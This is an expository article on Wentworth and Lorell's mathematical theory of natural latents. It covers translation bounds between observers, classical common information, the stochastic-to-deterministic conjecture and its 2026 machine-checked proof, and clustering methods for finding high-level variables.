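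However, the guarantee runs in only one direction, so Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. Bob may also have no single concept that matches Alice's, since the theorem applies equally to all of his latents taken together. And the function that converts one latent into the other may be impractical to compute, as with Erik and colleagues' scrambled message.

Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that many observers will represent natural latents directly. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, and has limited room to store or transmit information, benefits from using the smallest mediator. A system that can't rely on any one of its inputs benefits from tracking what several inputs each reveal on their own, and the natural latent is the most informative variable of that kind. They describe these efficiency arguments as intuitive, and their theorems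 cover only which variables determine which others.

### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with a biased coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's probability of landing heads and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which for heads and tails is the more common result. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

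Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches. The coin's bias, Λ, mediates exactly between them, because the flips are independent given Λ. Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch. The first batch determines this median, so H(Λ′|X₁) = 0. The second batch nearly determines it, because both batches will have the same median unless the coin is close to fair.

A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves the first median in doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which has a probability of 0.06. In that range, the uncertainty is roughly one bit, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell used a short program to sum over all of the roughly one million possible pairs of head counts, each from 0 to 1,000, and found that H(Λ′|X₂) = 0.058 bits.

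Their statement of the theorem uses one figure, ε, for both redundancy errors. With no mediation error and ε = 0.058, it gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Tracking the two redundancy errors separately, which is left as an exercise, improves this bound. One of the errors is zero, so the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits, and someone who guessed the median from the bias would be wrong only about 1.3% of the time.

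The example tests the theorem, but the median isn't a natural latent. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the median accounts for at most one of those bits. For instance, two batches from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time will each contain around 900 heads, but you can tell from their medians only that heads was more common.

The bias, by contrast, mediates perfectly, but no finite batch reveals all of its infinitely many digits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore treats the bias of a die as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision". With coarse rounding, either batch nearly always reveals the rounded bias, but the rounded bias explains less of the resemblance between the batches. Finer rounding has the reverse effect. Grouping the flips into large batches also matters, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias.

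### When an exact natural latent exists

Many systems have no exact natural latent. If one exists, redundancy requires that

f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

This is a deterministic constraint, like those in the telephone theorem. Mediation then requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the constraint's value. Conversely, if the parts satisfy such a constraint and are independent given its value, that value meets both conditions. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if the parts are independent given a deterministic constraint between them.

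The two parts can also be the same system at two times. Wentworth and Lorell describe a Markov chain that almost certainly conserves one component of its state over a long period while thoroughly scrambling the rest. The conserved component is then approximately a natural latent between the beginning and the end. In an isolated gas, that component is the energy. The telephone theorem led to the same quantity, but natural latents need only two snapshots instead of an infinite sequence.

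The entropy of an exact natural latent always equals the mutual information between the parts. Because X₁ determines Λ, adding Λ to X₁ changes nothing, and the chain rule gives

I(X₁;X₂) = I(X₁,Λ;X₂) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The last term is zero because Λ mediates. And I(Λ;X₂) = H(Λ), because X₂ also determines Λ. Therefore

H(Λ) = I(X₁;X₂)

For the two wires, both are 1 bit. Mutual information is normally just a number, and there may be no variable that carries those bits. An exact natural latent is a variable that does.

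For variables with finitely many values, we can read the condition off a table of probabilities. Here the table has a row for each of the four values of V₁ and a column for each of the four values of V₂. The pairs that can occur form two square blocks, one where both wires carry a 0 and one where both carry a 1, and every other cell is empty. B identifies the block. Within each block, all four cells have probability 1/8, so the voltages are independent there. An exact natural latent requires that the possible pairs fall into blocks that share no row or column, and that the variables are independent within each block. If there is only one block, the variables must be independent altogether, and the natural latent is a constant.

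### Common information

Information theorists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name of common information. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, introduce it with two sets of images, one of aeroplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. Intuitively, the common information is the number of bits it takes to describe the sky. Its two standard definitions correspond to the two conditions for a natural latent.

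In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of X₁ and X₂ as the entropy of the largest variable that Alice can compute from X₁ and Bob can separately compute from X₂, with both certain to get the same answer. That variable is the largest redundant variable in Wentworth and Lorell's terms. It always exists when X₁ and X₂ have finitely many values, and in the table it is the name of the block.

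In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how much information a latent must carry about two parts, X₁ and X₂, to fully explain the correlation between them. Wyner's common information is the smallest value of I(Λ;X₁,X₂) among all latents Λ that mediate between X₁ and X₂.

Mutual information always lies between these two quantities:

Gács–Körner ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ Wyner

An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal, as *two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out in connecting this literature to Wentworth and Lorell's work. The wires show how they can come apart:

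| Two wires | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy, unrelated wobbles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect copy, wobbles that agree 90% of the time | 1 | 1.53 | 1.87 |
| Copy wrong 10% of the time, unrelated wobbles | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

In the second case, where the wires share a power supply, the blocks remain, but the voltages are no longer independent within each block, so B is redundant but doesn't mediate. In the third case, the copying errors fill in the empty cells, so the whole table becomes one block and only a constant is exactly redundant.

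Ahlswede and Körner (2006), in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, which reproduces a manuscript from 1974, proved that it is enough to check one of the two equalities. If Wyner's quantity equals the mutual information, then the Gács–Körner quantity does too, and vice versa. To see why, note that any exact mediator satisfies

I(Λ;X₁,X₂) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)

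If Wyner's quantity equals the mutual information, some mediator Λ makes the last two terms zero. For any pair of values that can occur together, the probabilities for Λ given X₁ alone are then the same as those given X₂ alone. These probabilities therefore stay the same along each row and column of the table, and so throughout each block. This means that within a block, Λ is independent of the pair (X₁, X₂). The name of the block is redundant, so Λ, being a mediator, determines it. Knowing Λ therefore gives no more information about X₁ and X₂ than knowing the block, so the block must also mediate.

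Wyner rejected the Gács–Körner quantity because it depends only on which cells of the table are empty, not on the actual probabilities. Ahlswede and Körner replied that a quantity called common information should never exceed the mutual information, as Wyner's usually does. They considered it meaningless to ask which definition was right, since each applies to a different coding scheme. The two quantities are equal when a system has an exact natural latent.

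Researchers in cryptography also arrived at the same condition before Wentworth and Lorell did. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, call a pair of variables "perfectly resolvable" if some variable Q satisfies

H(Q|X) = H(Q|Y) = I(X;Y|Q) = 0

This is the definition of an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's contribution is to use it to guarantee that one observer's concept will translate into another's.

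The older results also show how fragile the exact condition is. Suppose X₁ contains a fair coin toss and X₂ contains a copy of it. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* calculates that if a fresh toss replaces the copy 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner quantity falls from 1 bit to zero.

Giving Alice and Bob more data doesn't get around this. In Gács and Körner's original definition, Alice and Bob each see a long series of independent draws from X₁ and X₂ and try to extract a common variable, and their answers may leave a small amount of uncertainty per draw. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) gives a simplified proof that they still can't extract anything, even at a low rate, unless the table has more than one block.

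Exact natural latents are therefore rare outside systems that somebody designed. For two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution and are correlated but not identical, *approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows that an exact natural latent can't carry any information at all. Real applications need the approximate theorem, and Wyner's quantity sets a limit on how well it can do. According to *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), the gap between Wyner's quantity and the mutual information is the smallest possible value, among exact mediators, of

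I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)

Each of these terms is at most the corresponding redundancy error. When the copying circuit is wrong 10% of the time, the gap is 0.34 bits. So if a latent fully explains the connection between the wires, its redundancy errors must add up to at least 0.34 bits.

### What Alice has to assume about Bob

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything in X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about the rest of the world. This assumption may be nearly true for observers who have each seen much of the same environment, but two real observers will rarely agree exactly.

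The guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't require this or specify where to draw the boundary. With a different boundary, the natural latent may be a different variable or may not exist.

Finally, Bob's latent has to account for everything the two parts have in common, and many observers don't need a latent that does. Suppose the gas has eight equally likely temperatures, and Bob is an animal that only needs to know whether the temperature is one of the four hotter or the four cooler ones. Bob could notice that the two regions always have exactly the same temperature, but its one-bit latent doesn't fully account for this, so the mediation error is 2 bits. Knowing only Bob's latent also leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the temperature.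 The approximate theorem still holds, but it guarantees very little. Bob's latent is redundant, so Alice can compute it from the temperature, but she can't recover the temperature from it.

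## Do the guarantees survive when the conditions hold only roughly?

Unlike Alice and Bob in the theorems, real observers have latents that satisfy mediation and redundancy only approximately, and their predictions differ slightly. Errors in mediation and redundancy do limited harm because the bound on translation adds them up, but a modest difference in predictions can make the translation fail completely. Wentworth and Lorell also had to decide what should count as a redundancy error, and the mathematics behind that choice delayed their work by more than a year.

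### Fog and goose pimples

Suppose a bathroom is equally likely to be at any of eight temperatures. At the four colder ones the mirror is foggy and Alice has goose pimples, and at the four warmer ones neither happens. Let X₁ be the state of the mirror and X₂ the state of Alice's skin. If Alice uses the temperature as her latent, it mediates between them. She gets the same information about the temperature from either one, which is the half of the range it lies in. She still can't determine its value, because four temperatures remain possible, which is 2 bits of uncertainty.

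A looser version of this example comes from a reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), whose title uses the logician's sign for "there exists". The temperature is a stochastic natural latent, which satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

A deterministic natural latent must satisfy the stricter redundancy conditions of the translation theorem, H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε. The temperature meets the looser conditions with no error, but its H(Λ|X₁) is 2 bits. A latent that records only whether the room is cold meets both sets of conditions with no error.

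The translation theorem fails for the temperature. Bob can use "cold or not" as his latent, because it also mediates, but knowing Bob's latent still leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. With stochastic latents, Alice can be sure only that her latent and Bob's carry the same information about the mirror and the skin. She could add a private coin toss to her latent and still satisfy all the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell, who built an earlier paper on stochastic latents, complain that this put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in it.

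The theory keeps stochastic natural latents because they cover more cases than deterministic ones. For example, let Λ be the exact bias of a coin and let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of 1,000 flips. H(Λ|X₁) is not small, however many flips the batch contains. But adding X₂ to X₁ only doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which provides half a bit of further information about the bias. The bias is therefore a stochastic natural latent with two redundancy errors of half a bit each, while the two batches share 3.9 bits of information. Stochastic latents are also easier to look for in data, because a researcher only needs to find three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

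Even the looser errors can't always be tiny. For example, if the readings of two thermometers follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99, they share 2.8 bits of information. The formula in *approximate natural latents have exact prices* implies that every latent for this pair has at least one error of 0.2 bits or more. As the correlation approaches 1, the shared information grows without limit, but this minimum rises only to 0.21 bits.

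### A bounty and a mistaken proof

In the bathroom, Alice can turn her stochastic latent into a deterministic one by merging the temperatures that make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one also exists with errors only a few times larger. When the errors are zero, this is easy to prove, because the name of the block in the table of probabilities is the deterministic latent. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case. A factor of two or three was enough, but the proof had to hold for large errors as well as small ones.

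The obvious approach is to round the latent, but nobody could say how coarsely. One person considered two flips of a coin that lands heads with probability k or 1 − k. The best latent is the bias when k is below about 0.08, but a constant is better just above that. At the crossing point, each choice has a largest error of about 0.4 bits, and no proposed general rule switched between them at the right value of k.

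Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in August 2025. They began by resampling the latent. In the bathroom example, this means looking at the mirror and drawing a temperature at random from those that fit. The new latent depends on the mirror alone, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) argued that the other redundancy error is at most nine times as large as the original errors. They then considered a latent for which reducing any one error would increase another. They showed that any two of its values that fit the same observation give the same predictions about one of the parts. Those values can be merged without increasing any error, which leaves a deterministic latent.

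Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had meant to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared first. They worked through it to learn the methods and perhaps improve the factor of nine. In October 2025, after about twenty hours of work, they found that the resampling step was wrong.

The argument for that step first shrinks the problem. Replace Λ with a latent that reveals Λ only once in a million times and is otherwise blank. All the errors shrink by the same factor, so it seems enough to prove the bound for tiny errors. For two distributions that are very close together, the KL divergence is approximately

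D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

when measured with natural logarithms. The right-hand side is an ordinary squared distance. The argument then gets from one distribution to another in three short hops of at most √ε each. The whole trip is at most 3√ε long, and squaring it gives 9ε.

But the approximation requires P(x)/Q(x) to be close to 1, and shrinking both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. If P gives an event 10,000 times the probability that Q does, the true contribution to the divergence is about 4.2 times the approximate one, however rare the event is.

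Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the claim itself, in which the error grew by a factor of more than ten, and Lorell helped them strengthen it. One of the stronger versions looks like this, leaving out a fourth combination that is rarer still:

| X₁ | X₂ | Probability | Chance that Λ = 1 | Chance that resampled Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | about 1/2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
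| 1 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁸³ | 1 in 20 million | 1/2 |

Here the resampled latent depends only on X₂. The rare third row produces nearly all of the error. Before resampling, someone who knows only that X₂ = 0 expects Λ to be a fair coin toss, but in this row Λ is almost always 0, so the error is one bit. After resampling, Λ is 1 half the time. Someone who knows only that X₁ = 1 gives that result a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸³, so it adds about 274 bits of error when it happens, or 137 on average. The error has grown 137-fold, and making the third row even rarer can increase that factor without limit.

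Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests and taken them for rounding errors. A few days into checking the problem, Wentworth was more than 80% confident that it was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of the theory.

### A different measure of error

Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, rescued the resampling step two weeks later by changing how to measure errors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

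JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Its square root is a true distance, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and the argument by short hops works without approximation. One redundancy error of the resampled latent is zero, and each of its other two errors is at most five times the sum of the original latent's three errors.

The measure also stops the counterexample from working. M gives every event at least half the probability that P does, so the penalty for any event is at most one bit, however surprising the event is. The third row of the table then contributes at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸³ bits, before or after resampling.

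This repaired one step for one measure, but the translation theorem uses conditional entropy and KL divergence. Lorell didn't know whether the whole theory should switch measures, and wanted a better reason for choosing one than that it makes a proof work. A reader defended KL divergence because it has a meaning independent of the proof, as the amount by which prediction or compression of the world gets worse when using the wrong distribution.

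Meanwhile, the evidence for the original conjecture was getting stronger. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), Harwood and Gillen searched for the worst case by computer. When both parts had two possible values, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three values each, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79.

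Two simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂), which is small when the parts are nearly independent. A copy of X₁ mediates exactly, and its only error is H(X₁|X₂), which is small when X₂ nearly determines X₁. If every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smaller of these two, the conjecture would follow. But a commenter gave an example that rules this out. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k and are independent on the rest. The constant and the copy each have an error of k bits, while the shared half is an exact natural latent. A proof would have to handle latents that keep some distinctions and discard others.

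### The theorem of August 2026

Harwood and Gillen thought that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture "in the next year or two". Lorell announced a proof seven months later, in August 2026, after spending about a month directing language models to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The theorem covers any two variables X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values. It states that there is a single constant C such that every joint distribution has some function Γ = g(X₁,X₂) for which

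I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)]

whatever latent Λ we put on the right. The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one. The constant is the same for all distributions, however many values the variables have.

In the first proof C was 1,771. Others, also using language models, lowered it to 698 and then to 96. They also proved that C can't be lower than 1.948, so Harwood and Gillen's 1.82 was not the worst case. Another Lean proof extends the theorem to any number of parts, with a constant that depends on that number.

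Lorell did not explain the proof in prose. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that checked the code for the version with the constant of 698, reported that this version relies on the maximal correlation between X₁ and X₂. This is the highest correlation that any function of X₁ can have with any function of X₂. It equals 1 only when the table of probabilities splits into blocks, so it measures how close the parts come to sharing an exact variable. The proof shows that a good Γ exists but not how to build it from Λ, and Lorell lists a constructive proof among the next goals.

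One participant disliked that the theorem adds the errors together. It would be more useful to find a Γ that mediates at least as well as Λ and has redundancy errors at most a constant times larger. Claude Opus 5 supplied a counterexample to this stronger form. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, so that the two share 0.531 bits. Let Λ reveal X₁ with probability 1% and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its redundancy errors total 0.0047 bits. A constant latent mediates slightly worse than Λ, with an error of 0.531 bits. Any other function of the two bits has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times Λ's total. This ratio grows without limit as the probability that Λ reveals X₁ approaches zero.

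In this example, Λ is a weighted random choice between two deterministic latents, which no single function of X₁ and X₂ can reproduce. Lorell's theorem avoids this difficulty because it uses the sum of the errors, which is 0.531 bits for the constant latent and 0.530 for Λ.

### What depended on the faulty step

The resampling theorem supported the August 2025 proof, and Wentworth and Lorell had expected to base nearly all their later work on that proof. They planned to largely replace stochastic latents with deterministic ones, search data for triples of variables in which each variable mediates between the other two, and compute the deterministic constraint behind each triple. Without the conjecture, they could not be sure that such a constraint existed.

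The flaw did not affect the translation theorem, which Wentworth and Lorell published in September 2025, a month before the flaw came to light. They state the theorem directly for deterministic latents, and its proof involves no resampling. For ten months, though, they couldn't say how much they had lost by restricting it to deterministic latents. The 2026 result shows that whenever a sufficiently good stochastic latent exists, a good deterministic latent also exists.

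The size of the factor C still matters in practice. For the two batches of coin flips, the stochastic errors of the bias add up to 1 bit. With C = 96, the theorem would guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent already has a total error of only 3.9 bits. The guarantee becomes useful only when the stochastic errors are below a few hundredths of a bit.

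### Observers who nearly agree

All of these results assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they observe. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a June 2024 post by Wentworth, shows that a small difference in their probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, does not guarantee a small difference in their natural latents.

Alice and Bob watch a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. X₁ is the message that goes in and X₂ is what comes out. If the channel works, X₂ is a copy of X₁, and if it is broken, X₂ is a million random bits unrelated to X₁. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

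The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in each direction. For instance, the probability that a message arrives intact is about 2⁵⁰ times smaller under Bob's distribution than under Alice's. Fifty bits is very little compared with the two million they observe.

Alice can use the message as her latent. It mediates exactly, and she can read it from either end unless the channel is broken, so its only error is about 10⁶/2⁵⁰ bits, or a billionth of a bit. Bob thinks the two ends are unrelated, so he can use a constant as his latent, and its only error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are very nearly natural, even though Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

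If the message has N bits and the probability is 2⁻ᵏ instead of 2⁻⁵⁰, the divergence is about k bits, the errors are about N/2ᵏ, and the latents differ by N bits. N can be very large while N/2ᵏ stays small, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

Readers disagreed about whether this is a defect. One argued that a little evidence should be able to change someone's concepts, as when a short paper settles which of two theories of the brain is right. If Bob saw the first hundred bits of a message arrive intact, he would become almost certain that the channel worked and would want Alice's latent. The same reader doubted that people and language models differ as Alice and Bob do, because their experience overlaps so much. Alternatively, a sensible observer might keep a separate latent for each hypothesis about the channel and weigh the hypotheses against each other.

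Wentworth suggested that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness, but was reluctant to give it up because of its links to information theory and thermodynamics. In July 2024 the post gained a partial answer, which uses a particular latent from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, made by redrawing each variable given all the others. If Alice and Bob both build their latents this way over n variables, then on average over Alice's distribution

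D(P(Λ|X)‖Q(Λ|X)) ≤ n D(P‖Q)

where P is Alice's distribution and Q is Bob's. Redrawing one variable uses only its conditional distribution given the rest, and on average the two observers' versions of that can't differ by more than their whole distributions do. Adding up the n variables gives the bound.

For the channel, n is 2 and the bound is about 100 bits, far less than a million. Alice and Bob roughly agree on what each value of the latent would imply about the message. But Alice's latent nearly always contains the message and Bob's is nearly always noise, so the two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal. For an image with a thousand pixels, the same 50-bit disagreement would give a bound of 50,000 bits. The post calls the bound "mediocre" and says a better proof could probably reduce the factor of n. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell still had no theorem that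 holds when probability distributions agree only approximately, though they say a version of the theory based on program lengths partly avoids the problem.

### Using the results

Someone with data from two parts of a system can rely on the original bound if they measure the stricter errors directly. Suppose Alice's redundancy errors are 0.02 bits each and Bob's mediation error is 0.01 bits. Given Bob's latent, at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty remain about Alice's, so the best guess is right at least 97.5% of the time. If the search finds only a stochastic latent, it is better to look for a deterministic one and measure its errors than to rely on a bound with a constant of 96. Harwood and Gillen's searches suggest that the best deterministic latent will usually have no more than about twice the stochastic latent's error. Grouping the data into a few large batches also helps, because the proven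 error bounds grow with the number of parts.

None of this protects against observers who predict differently. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a result that offers a partial check. If the same latent stays natural when the observers' distributions are mixed in various proportions, it is approximately natural for each observer separately. Alice's message fails this check because, in an equal mixture of the working and broken channels, the output leaves about half a million bits of uncertainty about the input.

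## How can the high-level variables be found when nobody names them?

The theorems help someone who already has a latent in mind. A physicist can propose the temperature of a gas, measure its errors in bits, and learn how far the guarantee extends. A program that receives only pixels, or an infant who can't yet talk, has no candidate to start from. The simplest way to get candidates is to look for clusters, which are groups of similar things.

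### Labels and parameters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008) describes each object as a point in a space with one axis for every property. A robin's coordinates include its mass, volume, colour and each letter of its DNA. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters close together, while penguins and ostriches lie farther out. A cluster may have no property that belongs to all its members and only to them. "Feathered flying things" is wrong about penguins, but a listener can still use it to identify the cluster of birds. On this view, people notice the clusters before they attach words to them.

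Wentworth and Lorell argue that a cluster supplies two natural latents. One is the label for the kind of thing a particular object is. For example, "dog" is a latent over the features of a single animal. We can recognise a dog from its face, its bark or its genome, and once we know it is a dog, many of these features are of little further use in predicting one another.

The other is the set of parameters that describe the whole kind, such as how many legs dogs usually have and how much their weights vary. These are a latent over many dogs. They can't be learned from one dog, because it might have lost a leg, but two random samples of a thousand dogs give nearly the same estimates. Given the parameters, the two samples are also nearly independent, as long as they don't contain many close relatives.

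People use such parameters without knowing most of their values. One example is the typical dog genome, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. Wentworth and Lorell treat it as an open question why people organise their thoughts around a quantity they mostly don't know.

The label and the parameters also depend on each other. We need to know which animals are dogs to calculate the statistics of dogs, and we need the statistics to decide which animals are dogs. A reader objected that this makes the definition circular. The answer from Wentworth and Lorell is that two different equations in two unknowns are not circular in any harmful sense, and usually have a small number of separate solutions. Standard clustering algorithms find one as follows:

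1. Guess the parameters of each cluster.
2. Use them to calculate how probable it is that each object belongs to each cluster.
3. Recalculate the parameters from those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round takes little compute, because the number of operations is roughly proportional to the number of objects times clusters times features. Different starting guesses can lead to different solutions, and someone still has to supply the features.

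### A test on flowers

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell use clusters to explain how children learn words. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of a million bits each. A child who considered every way of sorting them into dogs and non-dogs would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labelled examples, since each label supplies at most one bit of information. Real children need only a handful, so they must have a short list of candidate meanings before they hear the word. Clusters would provide that list. Once the child has the clusters, a single labelled example of each is nearly enough.

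For this to explain communication, Alice's clusters have to match Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell tested whether they do on a standard dataset of sepal and petal lengths and widths for about 150 irises. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points, with one run standing in for Alice and the other for Bob.

They used a looser redundancy condition than the one in the translation theorem, based on how much information about the label is lost when one measurement is left out. Over the four measurements, these losses add up to 0.17 bits in Alice's run and 0.25 in Bob's. In each run, about 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the label also remain when all four measurements are known. From these figures they calculated that Bob's label should leave at most 0.37 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, and Alice's at most 0.44 bits about Bob's. For the actual flowers, the uncertainty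 was 0.22 bits in both directions. Each label has an entropy of 1.57 bits, about what three equally common clusters would give.

The clusters therefore mostly match, but the test was easy because both runs used the same algorithm and the same flowers. The calculation also treats the mediation error as zero. That is true of the fitted model, which assumes that the measurements are independent within a cluster, but it isn't true of irises, because flowers of the same species with longer sepals tend to have wider ones. Finally, the two fitted models predict slightly different distributions of new flowers, and the bound doesn't account for this.

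### Twenty features, two kinds

Leaving out one measurement is an easy test to pass. The translation theorem requires each part to reveal the latent by itself, which a single feature rarely does. Suppose an island has two equally common kinds of beetle, and a naturalist records twenty yes-or-no features of each beetle. Each feature has the value typical of the beetle's kind with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The kind then mediates exactly between the features, so only the redundancy errors matter.

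After seeing one feature, the naturalist has this much doubt about the kind:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

If the two parts are single features, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that any other mediator leaves at most 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the kind. The kind has 1 bit of entropy, so the guarantee is nearly empty.

Now let each part be a group of ten features. Each feature multiplies the odds in favour of one kind by 9, so a beetle with m typical features and 10 − m untypical ones has odds of 9^(2m−10) in favour of its true kind. The average doubt is

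Σ C(10,m) 0.9^m 0.1^(10−m) log₂(1 + 9^(10−2m)) = 0.0027 bits

where C(10,m) is the number of ways to choose which m features are typical. Nearly all of this comes from close calls. The features split five against five 0.15% of the time, which leaves a full bit of doubt. They split six against four 1.1% of the time, leaving 0.095 bits.

| Features in each group | Doubt about the kind (bits) | Guarantee from two groups (bits) |
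|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0054 |

When the features are split into two groups of ten, someone who knows any exact mediator between the groups can guess the beetle's kind and be wrong at most 0.27% of the time. Bob's latent doesn't have to meet an extra condition for the split, because if it makes all twenty features independent of one another, it also makes the two groups independent.

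However, grouping can increase the mediation error. Suppose each feature in the first group has a partner in the second, and the partners share 0.05 bits that the kind doesn't explain, perhaps because bigger beetles have both longer legs and longer wings. The mediation error is 0.05 bits between two partners, but 0.5 bits between the two groups of ten. The naturalist should therefore keep related features in the same group. For a gas or a magnet, Wentworth and Lorell choose chunks that are far apart, so that local interactions fall inside a chunk or in the gaps between chunks.

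### The linear method

Clustering works when the latent is a label with a few values. Wentworth's first general method, from 2021, looked for quantities that vary continuously.

The direct approach is to calculate the probabilities for one part of a system given another. Wentworth notes that this problem is #P-complete for an unrestricted Bayes net. Such problems are as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, which is generally harder than finding one. But if every variable is a weighted sum of others plus normally distributed noise, a table of covariances describes the whole system, and the calculation becomes easy.

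*Background* describes an experiment on a network of 50,000 such variables, with random weights on the arrows between them. The method has three steps:

1. Choose two groups of variables, X and Y, that are far apart in the network.
2. Calculate the covariance of every variable in X with every variable in Y.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which splits this table into independent directions and gives the strength of each.

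The number of directions with a strength above zero is the number of high-level variables needed from X to predict Y. Each high-level variable is a weighted sum of the variables in X. For two groups of a thousand variables, the decomposition requires on the order of a billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

A comment on *Computing Natural Abstractions* suggests a shortcut that avoids choosing pairs of groups. If one region is large enough to contain many chunks that are far apart, all the variables that carry the shared information will vary together. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, should then pick out that information.

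Wentworth couldn't extend this method to chaotic systems, because a linear approximation of a small region doesn't show what information chaos will destroy. So Wentworth turned to the deterministic constraints of the telephone theorem. Finding these constraints is an optimisation problem, which can be difficult but doesn't require summing over every possible value of the noise.

### Redrawing every variable once

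In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell described a latent that can be built from the probabilities alone, with no guess about what it should represent. Take the actual values of all the variables. For each variable, draw a new value from its distribution given the actual values of all the others. The complete set of new values, X′, is the latent:

P(x′|x) = Π P(x′ᵢ|x₋ᵢ)

Here x₋ᵢ stands for every variable except the i-th. This procedure redraws all the variables once, at the same time, whereas the redundancy theory of 2022 redrew them one after another indefinitely.

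If a beetle lacks a stripe typical of its kind, its other nineteen features still leave almost no doubt about the kind, so redrawing gives it the stripe with a probability of about 0.9. The same happens to each of the other features, so the new beetle keeps the old one's kind but not its individual quirks. In general, if each variable contains the natural latent plus some noise of its own, redrawing keeps the latent and replaces the noise.

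Two theorems support the construction when there are at least three variables. They use the stochastic kind of redundancy error, which is the information about the latent that the other variables add to what one variable reveals. According to the first theorem, the mediation error of X′ is bounded by its redundancy error, so a researcher has only redundancy to check. According to the second, if any latent has a mediation error of ε₁ and redundancy errors of ε₂, then the redundancy error of X′ is at most

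9ε₁ + 7ε₂

So if X′ gives a bad result, no latent of any kind can be very good. The later proof that failed resampled the latent instead of the observed variables.

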